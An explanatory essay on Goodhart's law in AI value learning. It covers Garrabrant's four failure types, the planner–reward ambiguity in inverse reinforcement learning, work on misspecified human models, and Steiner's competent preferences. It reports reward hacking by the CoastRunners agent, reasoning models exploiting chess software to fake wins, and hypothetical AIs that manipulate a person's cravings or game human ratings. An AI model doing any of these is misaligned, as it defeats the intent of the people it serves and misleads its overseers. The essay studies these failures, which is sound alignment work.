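# Goodhart's law as optimization beyond the point where acceptable models of a person agree

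## Goodhart's law and the true utility function it assumes

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the United Kingdom, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which is now known as Goodhart's law. Goodhart (2006) kept that wording when he asked whether the law could explain the inflation record of Europe's monetary union. Most people know the law in a broader form that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note that Campbell's law, a similar idea from around the same time, arguably came first. It describes how people corrupt a social indicator once officials base decisions on it.

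Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), uses a school test as his example. Suppose a government wants students to get a general education, and it has a 100-question test whose results correlate with how much students know. It tells schools to do whatever raises the scores. Schools respond by teaching the 100 answers and nothing else, so the scores go up while the education gets worse. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, have the same problem. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a benchmark score tracks ability until developers start training and tuning for the score, after which it increasingly measures the tuning.

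The test score here is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that someone maximizes in place of what they want. To make the law precise, writers on AI usually represent what the person wants as a utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a number, higher for states the person prefers. Optimization is a search through the available options for one that scores high. It gets stronger as the search covers more options and selects more strictly for high scores. For example, a government optimizes test scores more strongly by redesigning every school around the test than by only publishing the results.

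Goodhart's law matters for value learning, the research problem of building an AI system that uses evidence such as people's behaviour or ratings to infer what they want, then acts on that inference. The inferred values are also a proxy, and a capable system may optimize them far harder than any government has optimized test scores.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In a post on the forum LessWrong, which the EA Forum dates to 30 December 2017, the researcher Scott Garrabrant wrote U for the proxy and V for the true goal. He argued that U can come apart from V through at least four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. As he put it in MIRI's *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the law "is not a single phenomenon". Manheim and Garrabrant then worked the post up into a paper. They imagine a regulator who can restrict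 a system to some of its possible states. A function gives each state its true value to the regulator, but the regulator cannot see that value and has to go by a metric, so it sets a threshold and permits only the states whose metric reaches it. A higher threshold means more pressure. (They write G and M for what Garrabrant had called V and U; his letters are the ones used below.)

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four. Let U = V + X, where X is random noise. A state with a very high U probably has a high V, but it probably also has a high X. If V and X are independent and have the same distribution, a state that scores 10 on U has an expected V of 5. Picking the state with the highest U is still the best choice available, but its expected V is lower than its U. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that nobody can avoid this effect, because no proxy is exact.

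The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that this is not a case of Goodhart's law. In basketball, height goes with ability, yet the best player may be only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not match him. Height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a measure among the very tall, so no regularity has collapsed. The post proposes keeping the name for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation always brings. That seems a fair objection to the simple model, because with well-behaved noise, selecting harder on U never lowers the expected V, whereas Goodhart was describing a regularity that breaks down.

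In extremal Goodhart, the correlation between proxy and goal can break down because states in which the proxy takes an extreme value may differ in kind from the ordinary states in which people observed the correlation. In Garrabrant's mathematical example, the proxy U and the goal V are correlated and each is normally distributed, but only points inside a circle of large radius n around the origin can occur. Suppose we draw k points at random and keep the one with the largest U. While k is modest, raising it tends to increase both U and V, because the two are correlated. As k goes to infinity, however, the chosen point approaches the point on the circle where U is largest, at which U = n and V = 0.

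If the correlation is 0.8, the winner's V is typically about 0.8 times its U until that line meets the circle, at roughly U = 0.78n and V = 0.62n. Beyond that point, each further gain in U forces V down along the arc, slowly at first and then steeply, until V reaches zero. Points that far out are too rare to have much effect on the correlation in the whole population, so no amount of ordinary data would have revealed this decline in advance.

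Manheim and Garrabrant separate two sources of extremal failure. Sometimes people fit too simple a relationship. A straight line may describe the observed range well but be badly wrong outside it, where terms that were too small to notice begin to dominate. In other cases the relationship itself changes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings predict damage accurately in a breeze but not in a hurricane.

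Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the world to raise U, whereas the earlier two types need only a choice among states. If V causes U, or some third factor causes both, U and V are correlated in what people observe. But someone can raise U in a way that does not affect V. A teacher who alters the grades in the register raises the grades without increasing learning. This can happen even when nobody is mistaken about how things work. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills. Building enough of them in one area slows the wind, so the model that justified building them no longer holds.

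Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. If that agent knows the regulator will choose by U, it has a reason to make high U coincide with what it wants. Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of this. The regulator's metric is again U = V + X. Another agent, who wants W, first narrows the options to those where the product of W and X is large. The product can be large because both are positive or because both are negative, so if X and W scatter evenly around zero, this step alone does not favour high W. But the regulator then picks the options with high U, which tend to have high X. This unknowingly removes the options where W and X are both negative, and those that remain tend to have high W.

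Their plainer example is the bounty that British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. Garrabrant thinks the adversarial mechanism is the main one behind Goodhart's original observation.

The taxonomy is still in use. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites it alongside later formal work on reward hacking, in which a system scores well by its reward while missing the point of the task. The taxonomy assumes V throughout, and none of its four definitions can be written without it. The noise in the regressional case is by definition the difference between U and V. The extremal case is bad only because V has fallen to zero, and the causal case depends on the direction of the causal arrow between U and V. In the adversarial case, the agent's W displaces the regulator's V.

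Critics of the taxonomy also assume V. The rival definition in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* opens with "Given a goal V". More recent mathematical work makes the same assumption. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that learn by trial and error from a reward. It states the law as a prediction that optimizing an imperfect proxy past some critical point lowers performance on "the true objective". Every version assumes that V has a definite value for every state and that the regulator's only handicap is not knowing those values.

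### Why the law seems to doom value learning

If people have such a V, the prospects for value learning look poor. The system learns some U from limited evidence, and U will not equal V exactly. More data shrinks the gap without closing it. The system then optimizes U hard, which is when the law predicts that a small difference becomes a large one. Steiner's closing post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, describes the resulting conclusion that human values are "a nigh-infinitely hard target", that missing it is bad, and that value learning therefore seems lost before anyone has built anything.

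Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make an unusually explicit case for the pessimistic conclusion. They argue that errors arise at two points. A trained model never fully satisfies the objective its developers gave it, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and training stops early. The objective also never fully captures what the developers meant. So a gap between proxy and goal is certain, and the important question is how that gap changes as optimization gets stronger.

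The argument here relies on theorems by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka about the discrepancy U − V. The outcome depends largely on how heavy the discrepancy's tail is, meaning how often extreme values occur, compared with the tail of V. If V has the heavier tail, a very high U mostly indicates a very high V, and further optimization keeps raising V. As the discrepancy's tail gets heavier, the correlation between U and V among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, and further optimization achieves nothing. If the tail is heavier still, the correlation becomes negative, and increasing U further lowers the expected V, in some cases without limit.

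These results strengthen the doom argument, but they also show that it requires more than a difference between U and V. The discrepancy must also have the heavier tail, because in the favourable case U and V differ and optimizing U is still worthwhile. Maier and colleagues think a heavier tail is likely for general-purpose AI, because the proxy leaves many dimensions of human preferences unconstrained and the error can grow along them. They concede that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and that nobody can measure the tail of the discrepancy without a formal expression for V, which nobody has. They conclude that developers cannot find the breaking point in advance and should therefore limit how hard they optimize. But without a formal expression for V, nobody can check that the harmful case is the usual one either, so that claim remains a judgement of plausibility.

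The paper also concedes that even a single person rarely has a coherent utility function, and that experiments show people violating the standard axioms for one. Yet throughout its mathematics, it measures failure against a true goal that assigns one number to every model a developer might train.

In many cases, assuming a true utility function does no harm. A well-known example in AI is the boat race described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent on the video game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats if possible. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress, but the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle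 and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to rewards for intermediate steps. Developers add these rewards to make a task easier to learn, but unless they choose them carefully, the best strategy for collecting the rewards may no longer be the best strategy for the task.

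The usual account fits this case very well. U is the score and V is finishing the race fast. The two went together among human players, but the agent searched more widely than they do and found an outcome where U was high and V was zero. Calling this a failure does not require settling a deep question about human values, because the researchers could have said beforehand what success looked like, and a burning boat would not have matched their description. They were wrong only about what maximizing the score would produce. The same holds for a newer case that Maier and colleagues cite. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to beat a strong chess engine, and they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win once they judged that they could not win by legal moves.

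Steiner agrees that assuming a true V handles cases of this sort well, but he objects to making the same assumption in value learning. There, V would have to cover everything a person cares about, even in situations nobody has encountered, and Steiner denies that people have any single V to be right or wrong about. He calls the usual true-utility framing "Absolute Goodhart" because it compares a system's values with one fixed set of human values. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of posts that he first published in 2021 and later rewrote, he replaces it with a model-relative framing called "Relative Goodhart", according to which pressure to make the world extremely good by one interpretation of human values often makes it bad by other interpretations.

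## Why different models of a person can fit the same evidence

Steiner's case against a single true V starts from the fact that people are physical systems. Nobody has found a utility function written out in a brain, so anyone who says what a person values has inferred it from behaviour, speech or brain activity. Steiner lists five choices this inference requires: which situation to consider the person in, which physical system counts as the person, which rule leads from the evidence to values, how to settle conflicts among the inferred values, and how to extend them to situations the person has never faced. He adds that no way of making these choices is privileged, and that different ways can give very different results. If he is right on both counts, a person has many candidate utility functions, and nothing makes one of them the true V.

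Suppose a man takes heroin every day and says he wishes he could stop. Each of the five choices affects what we conclude he wants. In a clinic on a good morning he would sign up for treatment, but in withdrawal he would give up his place for a dose. If his whole body counts as the person, the craving is one of his desires. If only the part of him that reflects and speaks counts, the craving is more like a cramp. Inferring his preferences from his purchases suggests that he wants heroin, while relying on what he says suggests that he wants to stop. Someone who settles the conflict by counting the hours he spends with each desire may side with the craving, and someone who asks which desire he is glad to have will side with the wish to stop. His past words and actions also might not reveal whether he wants to escape the damage or the dependence, which leaves it unclear whether his wish to stop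 would extend to a drug with the same pleasure and none of the harm.

Most people side with the wish to stop, and they are probably right. But both readings fit everything he does and says, so their reason for preferring one must come from something other than his behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

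### Behaviour fixes only a planner and a reward together

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains someone's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and researchers usually assume that the person acts to collect as much reward as possible, perhaps with some random error. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem "inherently ill-posed", because several reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no preference. Researchers can reduce the rest by watching the person act in more environments.

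Armstrong and Mindermann describe a further ambiguity that arises when the person may be irrational, and that more observation cannot remove. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes in a reward and returns a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so the planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), so any planner and reward that together produce π fit everything the person does.

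Suppose a woman orders porridge every morning from a menu of porridge and eggs. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward for porridge | Reward for eggs | What she orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Porridge |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Porridge |
| Indifferent: orders porridge whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Porridge |

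An assistant told to order what she wants should order porridge on the first interpretation and eggs on the second, while on the third it makes no difference. The last two are absurd as accounts of a real woman, but eggs can also be the right order on a sensible account. She might enjoy them more but wrongly believe that they are bad for her heart.

Watching her for longer does not help. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function is compatible with a person's policy π, even if the observer knows all of π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. This is because, for any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and returns π. They also prove a result about regret, the gap between what a policy earns and what the best policy would have earned. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half the worst regret that any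 policy could incur on any reward. So without an assumption about how rational the woman is, no strategy protects the assistant from doing badly by her.

### Why simplicity does not choose among them

Scientists often face this kind of problem, since infinitely many theories fit any finite data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing. One might expect a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity to rule out the absurd interpretations.

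Preferring the simplest model does not settle which one is right. Suppose the shortest program for a woman's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, is a million bits long. A model of her pairs a planner with a reward function, and applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The indifferent pair comes very close to that minimum. It needs only the policy, a short instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero everywhere. The rational pair needs a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else, plus an instruction to choose the action with the highest reward. The anti-rational pair needs the same program with two minus signs, one in the reward function and one in the planner.

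A sensible account of her is probably longer, because it has to describe how she goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner for those people would have to include the sizes of these effects. If this took 10,000 extra bits, a prior that halves the probability for each added bit would make the sensible pair 2^10,000 times less likely than the absurd ones.

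This last step is the weakest part of the argument, and the paper labels it a conjecture. Nobody can measure the complexity of a sensible account without having one. The argument about the minus signs is stronger. If (p, R) fits, so does the pair with the signs of both planner and reward reversed, and the two programs differ by a few symbols. So even if the sensible pair were the shortest of all, simplicity would barely distinguish it from a pair in which the woman wants the exact opposite.

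Both arguments depend on the programming language. A language could be designed to give the sensible pair a one-symbol name, but its designer would already have chosen the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign or taking a maximum, in short programs. They also consider several repairs. Counting running time as well as program length leaves the absurd pairs about as simple as before. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each absurd pair has a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes those three pairs but admits mixtures, such as one that treats the person as indifferent in half of all situations and rational in the rest.

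They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational, and that observation cannot supply these. They call these normative assumptions and compare their conclusion with Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People do guess each other's preferences, and their guesses often agree, so people must share some such assumptions.

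The post *Heroin model* describes an AI system that gets the assumptions wrong while also acting on the person. The AI can either force heroin on someone or leave them alone, and the person then takes one of five actions, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. To prevent manipulation, the designers have the AI treat the person's preferences as a historical fact that it cannot change. The AI manipulates the person anyway, because it can conclude that they always had a preference for heroin if given it first. It then counts the craving it caused as a preference it satisfied.

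The post then replaces the heroin with a sock. Someone who has received one sock goes looking for another. The formal structure is the same, but this time the inference seems fine. An observer who sees only actions cannot tell the two cases apart unless they already have a view about which behaviour is irrational.

### How far a small error in the human model moves the result

Designers make assumptions about how people choose. If roughly correct assumptions gave roughly correct values, the many compatible pairs would matter little in practice. Two papers test whether this is true and reach nearly opposite conclusions.

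*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies a learner that assumes people are noisily rational, choosing better options more often but not always. The learner infers the reward that makes the observed actions most probable under that assumption. The paper first shows that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, it is possible to construct a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest possible value.

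Hong and colleagues give an example with one unknown reward parameter between 0 and 1. The demonstrator behaves exactly as the learner assumes, except that when the parameter is almost 0, he greatly overrates a tiny range of actions around one particular action. If the learner sees only that action, it can infer a value near 1 even though the true value is almost 0. For this to happen, a person would have to be biased at exactly the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

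Their second result assumes, roughly, that once an action becomes less attractive as the reward parameter rises, it never becomes more attractive again as the parameter rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate improves. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average divergence between the assumed and the actual behaviour. The assumption seems natural, but it fails in a three-by-three grid they describe, where moving up is the best choice for low and high values of the parameter but not for values in between.

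They then ran experiments, first on three small grids where a goal was worth 3 points and a nearer square was worth 1. An agent moved in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated this risk or cared too little about the future, and the learner had to infer the value of the goal. In a second task, Lunar Lander, it had to infer where a spacecraft was trying to land. Ten people also flew the craft, and the researchers trained a single policy to imitate them. The participants tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's assumed model in steps from near-perfect flying towards the imitation policy, the error in the inferred reward fell. They found no point at which a small modelling error produced a terrible reward.

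This evidence is encouraging for narrow tasks, but in every experiment the learner already knew the task's structure and lacked only one number, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. A learner that has to infer everything a person cares about can make far more mistakes. The analysis also assumes that one reward fits the data best, so it doesn't address the ambiguity described above.

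Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, allow any reward function. They also object to Hong and colleagues' use of numerical distance between rewards to measure error, because a very small reward function and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. They instead use a distance based on rankings, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in reverse, and about 0.5 when the rankings are unrelated.

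They then consider a learner that has the right kind of model but with one parameter slightly off. One such parameter is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. They prove that if the learner's rate differs even slightly from the person's, the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds for any error about how the person believes actions lead to outcomes. An error about how random the person's choices are does not have this effect, because it does not change the ranking.

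A three-state example shows why the discount rate matters. A person can go straight to a destination, which is worth 5, or take a detour in two steps worth nothing. Suppose we add 990 to the first step of the detour and subtract 1,000 from the second. For someone who values the next step at 0.99 of the present one, the changes cancel (990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0), and they still go straight. For a planner that uses 0.98, the detour is now worth 990 − 980 = 10, so the planner switches to the detour while the person's behaviour stays the same. The added amounts can be as large as you like, in either direction, so some rewards that fit the person's behaviour equally well rank policies in nearly opposite ways for the planner. The learner returns only one reward, so it must differ from at least one of these by about half the distance between them or more.

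Errors about the consequences of actions work in a similar way. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where a person who steps right may slip diagonally. One reward function can reward a clean step right, while another can penalize it and compensate with larger rewards for diagonal slips. Both give the same average reward on the slippery grid, but on a grid without slips, the first leads an agent to go right and the second leads it to go left.

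These are worst cases, and no real person's reward would be +990 for one step of a walk and −1,000 for the next. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such strange rewards might restore some guarantees, provided the true reward is not excluded too. But their theorems show that the data do not rule out the strange rewards, so the designer has to exclude them, which is again a normative assumption. The two papers are consistent, since inference is stable when the designer has already fixed nearly everything about the reward but has no guarantee when the designer has fixed nothing.

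Results between these extremes suggest that the kind of error matters more than its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which assuming noisy rationality when the person was irrational in some other way hurt inference much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead may walk to a small nearby reward, and the learner concludes that they care little about the larger, distant one. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines errors about which options the person had. A shopper who could not properly evaluate the cheaper package buys the flashy one, and the robot concludes that they value flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot takes someone's choice for the worst possible one and updates towards the opposite of their true reward.

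The guarantees in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cover a demonstrator who is slightly wrong about the aim of the task. If a reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward transfers to new environments about as well as the demonstrator would perform there. The guarantees do not obviously cover a systematic bias, because there may be no reward close to the true one that explains the biased behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the common assumption that a person's policy stays the same over time, and infers preferences from people who are still learning how to get what they want.

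The addict's behaviour fits different preferences depending on how steeply we assume he discounts the future. With steep discounting, it fits a man who wants to be well but gives far too much weight to the present, and with ordinary discounting, it fits a man who prefers heroin to his health. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely, so a designer cannot simply look up the right value.

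### Whether the true values are missing or only hidden

A reader of Steiner's first post objected that his five choices show only that values are hard to infer. The reader thought it trivial that no simple description of beliefs and desires predicts a person perfectly, and said Steiner had not argued for the more interesting claim that none predicts well enough. The planner–reward result points to a different problem, which is that too many descriptions predict well. The objector still has a point about logic, since Armstrong and Mindermann do not deny that a true reward exists. They write of the "true decomposition" of a policy, and their theorems are about whether an observer can find it.

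A believer in V can therefore hold that some further fact picks out one pair. The obvious candidate is the person's own considered judgement, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that this judgement is unstable. People's answers to survey questions about their own values change with the order of the questions. In a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, people disagreed over which choice was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. A believer can call all of this error around a true answer, and no experiment would refute that. Steiner replied to the objector that he mainly opposes grading an AI against the person's actual utility function. This weaker claim is easier to defend, because nobody can use a standard for grading if nobody can state it.

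A more hopeful version of the objection is that values look messy only because nobody has found the right concept yet, as biology and markets once did. Nobody needs a formula for what makes a nail valuable, because competition and reputation lead manufacturers to produce useful nails, and economists can say when this stops working. Steiner answered that such a mechanism tracks what people want only in a world fairly close to ours, and that it breaks if the factory owner becomes clever enough or technology changes too much. Neither side can settle this now, because the answer depends partly on what future theory will look like.

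An AI can fail someone even if Steiner is right that there is no fact about what they want overall. On both readings of the addict, he does not want to starve, so an AI that starved him would fail him either way. The alignment problem therefore remains, though others have worried that Steiner's view removes it, because without a fact about what someone wants overall, there seems to be no fact about whether an AI serves them.

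### Whether brains or evolution could settle it

The theorem is only about behaviour, but the way a person reaches a decision can also help us tell models of them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. She loses only if Bob holds the last two tens, which is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and be relying on his manner. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and both explain the call. If we could read the procedure in her head, we could see whether it estimates the probability of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when that probability is high or low.

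So evidence about the brain can exclude some pairs, and it would presumably exclude the anti-rational planner early on. But reading Alice's procedure from her brain also requires interpreting which states represent the cards and which represent Bob's confidence. In the addict's case, a brain scan might reveal one circuit that drives his craving and another that supports his plans to quit. That would confirm that he is divided, as he had already told us, but it would not show which circuit reflects what he really wants.

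Evolutionary history also leaves more than one model of a person open. Some researchers explain biases as good strategies for the environments in which humans evolved, given limited time and brainpower. If this fully explained biases, one could infer people's goals from their strategies. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, "which is certainly not the case". A couple who use contraception, for example, are not making a mistake about reproduction. Steiner adds that we can use evolution to infer what people probably want only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want, and that this knowledge depends on how we choose to interpret other creatures. Evolutionary evidence still narrows the options, because an interpretation that made no sense for any other animal would probably be wrong for a human.

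### Whether Goodhart's law needs V at all

The same reader also argued that a proof of impossibility is stronger the more you grant your opponent. On this view, Goodhart's law shows that optimizing a proxy goes wrong even in the best case, where a true V exists and the proxy is close to it. Without V, things should be worse, or at least no better, so people can use the law as a warning without believing in V.

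This argument works as a reply to someone who plans to find the right values and then maximize them. The plan assumes that V exists, and the law shows how the plan fails even if that assumption is true. The argument does not work in general, because the law's conclusion is that V falls. If V does not exist, that conclusion has no meaning, so it cannot describe an even worse outcome. A proof that no route reaches a city within an hour on empty roads also covers busy roads, because the city is still there in heavy traffic, but removing V is more like removing the city.

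The pessimism also depends on V being a single exact target, so that any error misses it. If several descriptions of a person are equally good, a system might do well enough by satisfying all of them where they agree. That could be easier than finding a single correct description, or harder if the descriptions rarely agree. We can't tell which without first deciding which descriptions are acceptable. For example, the anti-rational account of the woman and her porridge fits her behaviour perfectly, but no one would want an assistant to use it.

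## What makes a model of a person acceptable

Steiner's restatement of Goodhart's law has content only if most models of a person do not count. One could model a woman who orders porridge as choosing it because she likes it least. If models like that count, any breakfast is wrong by some model of her, and any action is bad by some model of somebody, so the law would apply to every action. Steiner's posts contain two tests for which models count. A model should predict the person well for its size, and it should describe them in a way they would endorse.

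### Predicting well for its size

Steiner calls a preference competent if treating someone as an agent who has it helps predict their actions across many situations, especially ones they are likely to meet. His example is preferring two bananas to one. A man's stated preference for two is incompetent if his answer changes with the wording of the question or with which arguments he read first, people much like him disagree, and supposing that he has the preference explains nothing else he wants.

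The test measures how well a preference explains a person's behaviour, so a preference can pass even if it is never satisfied. Suppose an AI gives a man one banana a day. Steiner argues that the man's reactions are also evidence of what he wants. If he grumbles, or swaps his newspaper for a second banana, the simple hypothesis that he wants two explains this. Steiner is answering the objection that the best-fitting model is "he wants two, except when the AI gives him one", which would mean the AI could never go against his preferences.

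Steiner suggests that one way to measure competence is to subtract the bits of model complexity from the bits of predictive usefulness over some period. A bit is the information in one fair coin toss. Suppose a woman takes either one or two bananas each morning. With no model of her, recording a year of choices takes 365 bits. If she takes two on 95 percent of mornings, someone who knows this can record the year in about 105 bits, which saves 260. If describing the preference takes 50 bits, its score is 210. If she takes two on only 60 percent of mornings, the saving is about 11 bits and the score is −39. Over five years, the weaker preference would save 53 bits and score about 3, so the result depends on the period, which Steiner leaves open.

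A competent preference can be small. For example, a model of a person may cover only their breakfasts. Steiner compares a competent preference to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law leaves out most of what physicists know about molecules and fails under extreme conditions, but it is very useful within its limits. Steiner guesses that his picture involves something like ten thousand entities for one person, most of them overlapping.

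The shortest accurate model of a person may contain no preferences, so Steiner considers only "agent-shaped" models, in which something plays the role of preferences, for instance by guiding a search over actions or future states. This rules out the model in which the woman orders porridge regardless of the reward, because the reward has no effect in it. It does not obviously rule out the model in which she picks what she likes least, because she also uses reward to search the menu in that model.

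He also wants the models to account for human limits. Some sequence of movements that he is physically able to make would presumably cure cancer, and he does not make them. A model that treats every possible movement as an available option would imply that he prefers cancer to continue. A better model includes only actions he could think of and carry out, so his failure to cure cancer is not evidence about what he wants.

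For now, Steiner leaves it to common sense to decide which actions those are, and he does not define "agent-shaped" precisely either. He calls such steps "magic", meaning that they should be possible but nobody knows how to do them. *Goodhart: Endgame* still lists finding agent-shaped models of humans inside an AI's larger model of the world as an unsolved problem. This gap is serious because these two restrictions exclude more bad models than the arithmetic does.

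### Rival interpretations that both predict well

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the ordinary practice of predicting people from their beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". Steiner's earlier post *The Artificial Intentional Stance* is about how an AI could copy it. To model you as wanting to eat a strawberry, an AI needs to model the whole world in terms of what you can do with it. It cannot attach the desire to you and still model the strawberry as a collection of particles, because "eat" and "strawberry" are part of the same way of describing the world as "want". Steiner doubts that training this model for efficient prediction would produce the one people use. People's psychological models of each other have changed over history, so such models can vary at least that much.

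*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) had already argued that two different interpretations can both predict well. Dennett starts with a picture made of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the dots form rough vertical bars, the sender can instead give a short description of the bars and a list of exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one has found that description.

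In Dennett's example, two observers, Jones and Brown, bet on what the next dot will be. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors as noise. Brown has found some order in that noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder for each prediction. Both get rich. Brown claims that his pattern is more real, and Jones answers that his own lets him make more bets in the same time. Dennett thinks there may be no grounds for calling either wrong. Which pattern is better depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the observer can put into predicting. Steiner's formula is stricter because it always trades one bit of complexity for one bit of prediction.

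Dennett next has Jones and Brown interpret a woman called Ella. They agree on most of what she believes and wants, and both predict her well. When they disagree, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other, and nothing in the record lets either improve his interpretation. They might even disagree about whether she will kill herself. If she does, as Brown predicted, Dennett denies that Brown must have understood her better, because Jones can count the case as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. A close look at Ella's last moments would favour Brown, but it would require detail that both men had agreed to ignore when they chose to predict her from beliefs and desires. Dennett concludes that "no deeper fact of the matter" could show which interpretation gives her real beliefs.

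Dennett does not accept every interpretation. Someone might insist that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates in foil and so did not believe the gun was loaded, but they would then need another story to explain that fantasy. An interpretation that needs a new invention for each fact has failed, and in Steiner's terms each invention adds bits. The porridge account with the reversed wishes needs no inventions, but Dennett's interpreters would never propose it, because they look for rational coherence among a person's beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational coherence is one of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be inferred from behaviour.

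When two interpretations both pass, Dennett lets the observer choose between them on practical grounds. That is fine for someone placing bets, but much less satisfactory if the observer is an AI that will act on Ella's behalf, because Ella then has a stake in which interpretation it uses.

### Preferences that are obvious, and where they run out

Often the choice of model does not matter, because every good model agrees. Trainers once gave dolphins a fish for each piece of trash they removed from their pool, and the dolphins learned to hoard trash and hand it in one torn-off scrap at a time. Anyone who hears this story pictures a few variables, such as how much trash is in the pool and whether the dolphins get fish. A model in which the trainers want a clean pool predicts their behaviour far better than one in which they want a pool full of scraps. Steiner calls a preference on which good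 models agree this overwhelmingly a one-sided competent preference.

The CoastRunners researchers wanted the boat to finish the race. That preference is also one-sided, so nobody needs to ask which model of the researchers it came from. This suggests a simple safeguard, in which an AI checks its plans against people's competent preferences and rejects any that violate one.

Competent preferences conflict. A man may want bacon and also want to stay slim. Both preferences help predict what he does, and any breakfast goes against one of them. Steiner observes that every possible future for the universe is bad by some preference, so an AI that refused to violate any preference could do nothing. Competence can't rank the man's two preferences, because it measures how much a preference helps predict his behavior, and he may be very consistent about trivial things and confused about something he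 cares about deeply. Steiner adds that a preference that is useless for prediction can't be very important. This seems doubtful for wishes about rare events, such as how someone wants to be treated in a coma, unless the test gives weight to what people say about situations they have never been in.

The safeguard also misses outputs that people cannot competently judge. Suppose an AI writes policy proposals and learns from people's ratings. It finds a kind of proposal so intricate that ratings depend on the order of the paragraphs, and it produces the versions that happen to be rated highly. People have no competent preference against these proposals, since their opinions of them are close to noise, but there is still a natural complaint about how the AI used the ratings.

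### How people want to be modelled

Steiner uses "meta-preferences" to mean preferences about how others infer, rank or reconcile one's preferences. Suppose an AI picks the option that produces more paperclips whenever human moral intuitions are evenly balanced. People might have no settled objection to that option in any single case, but they would object to the rule for breaking ties.

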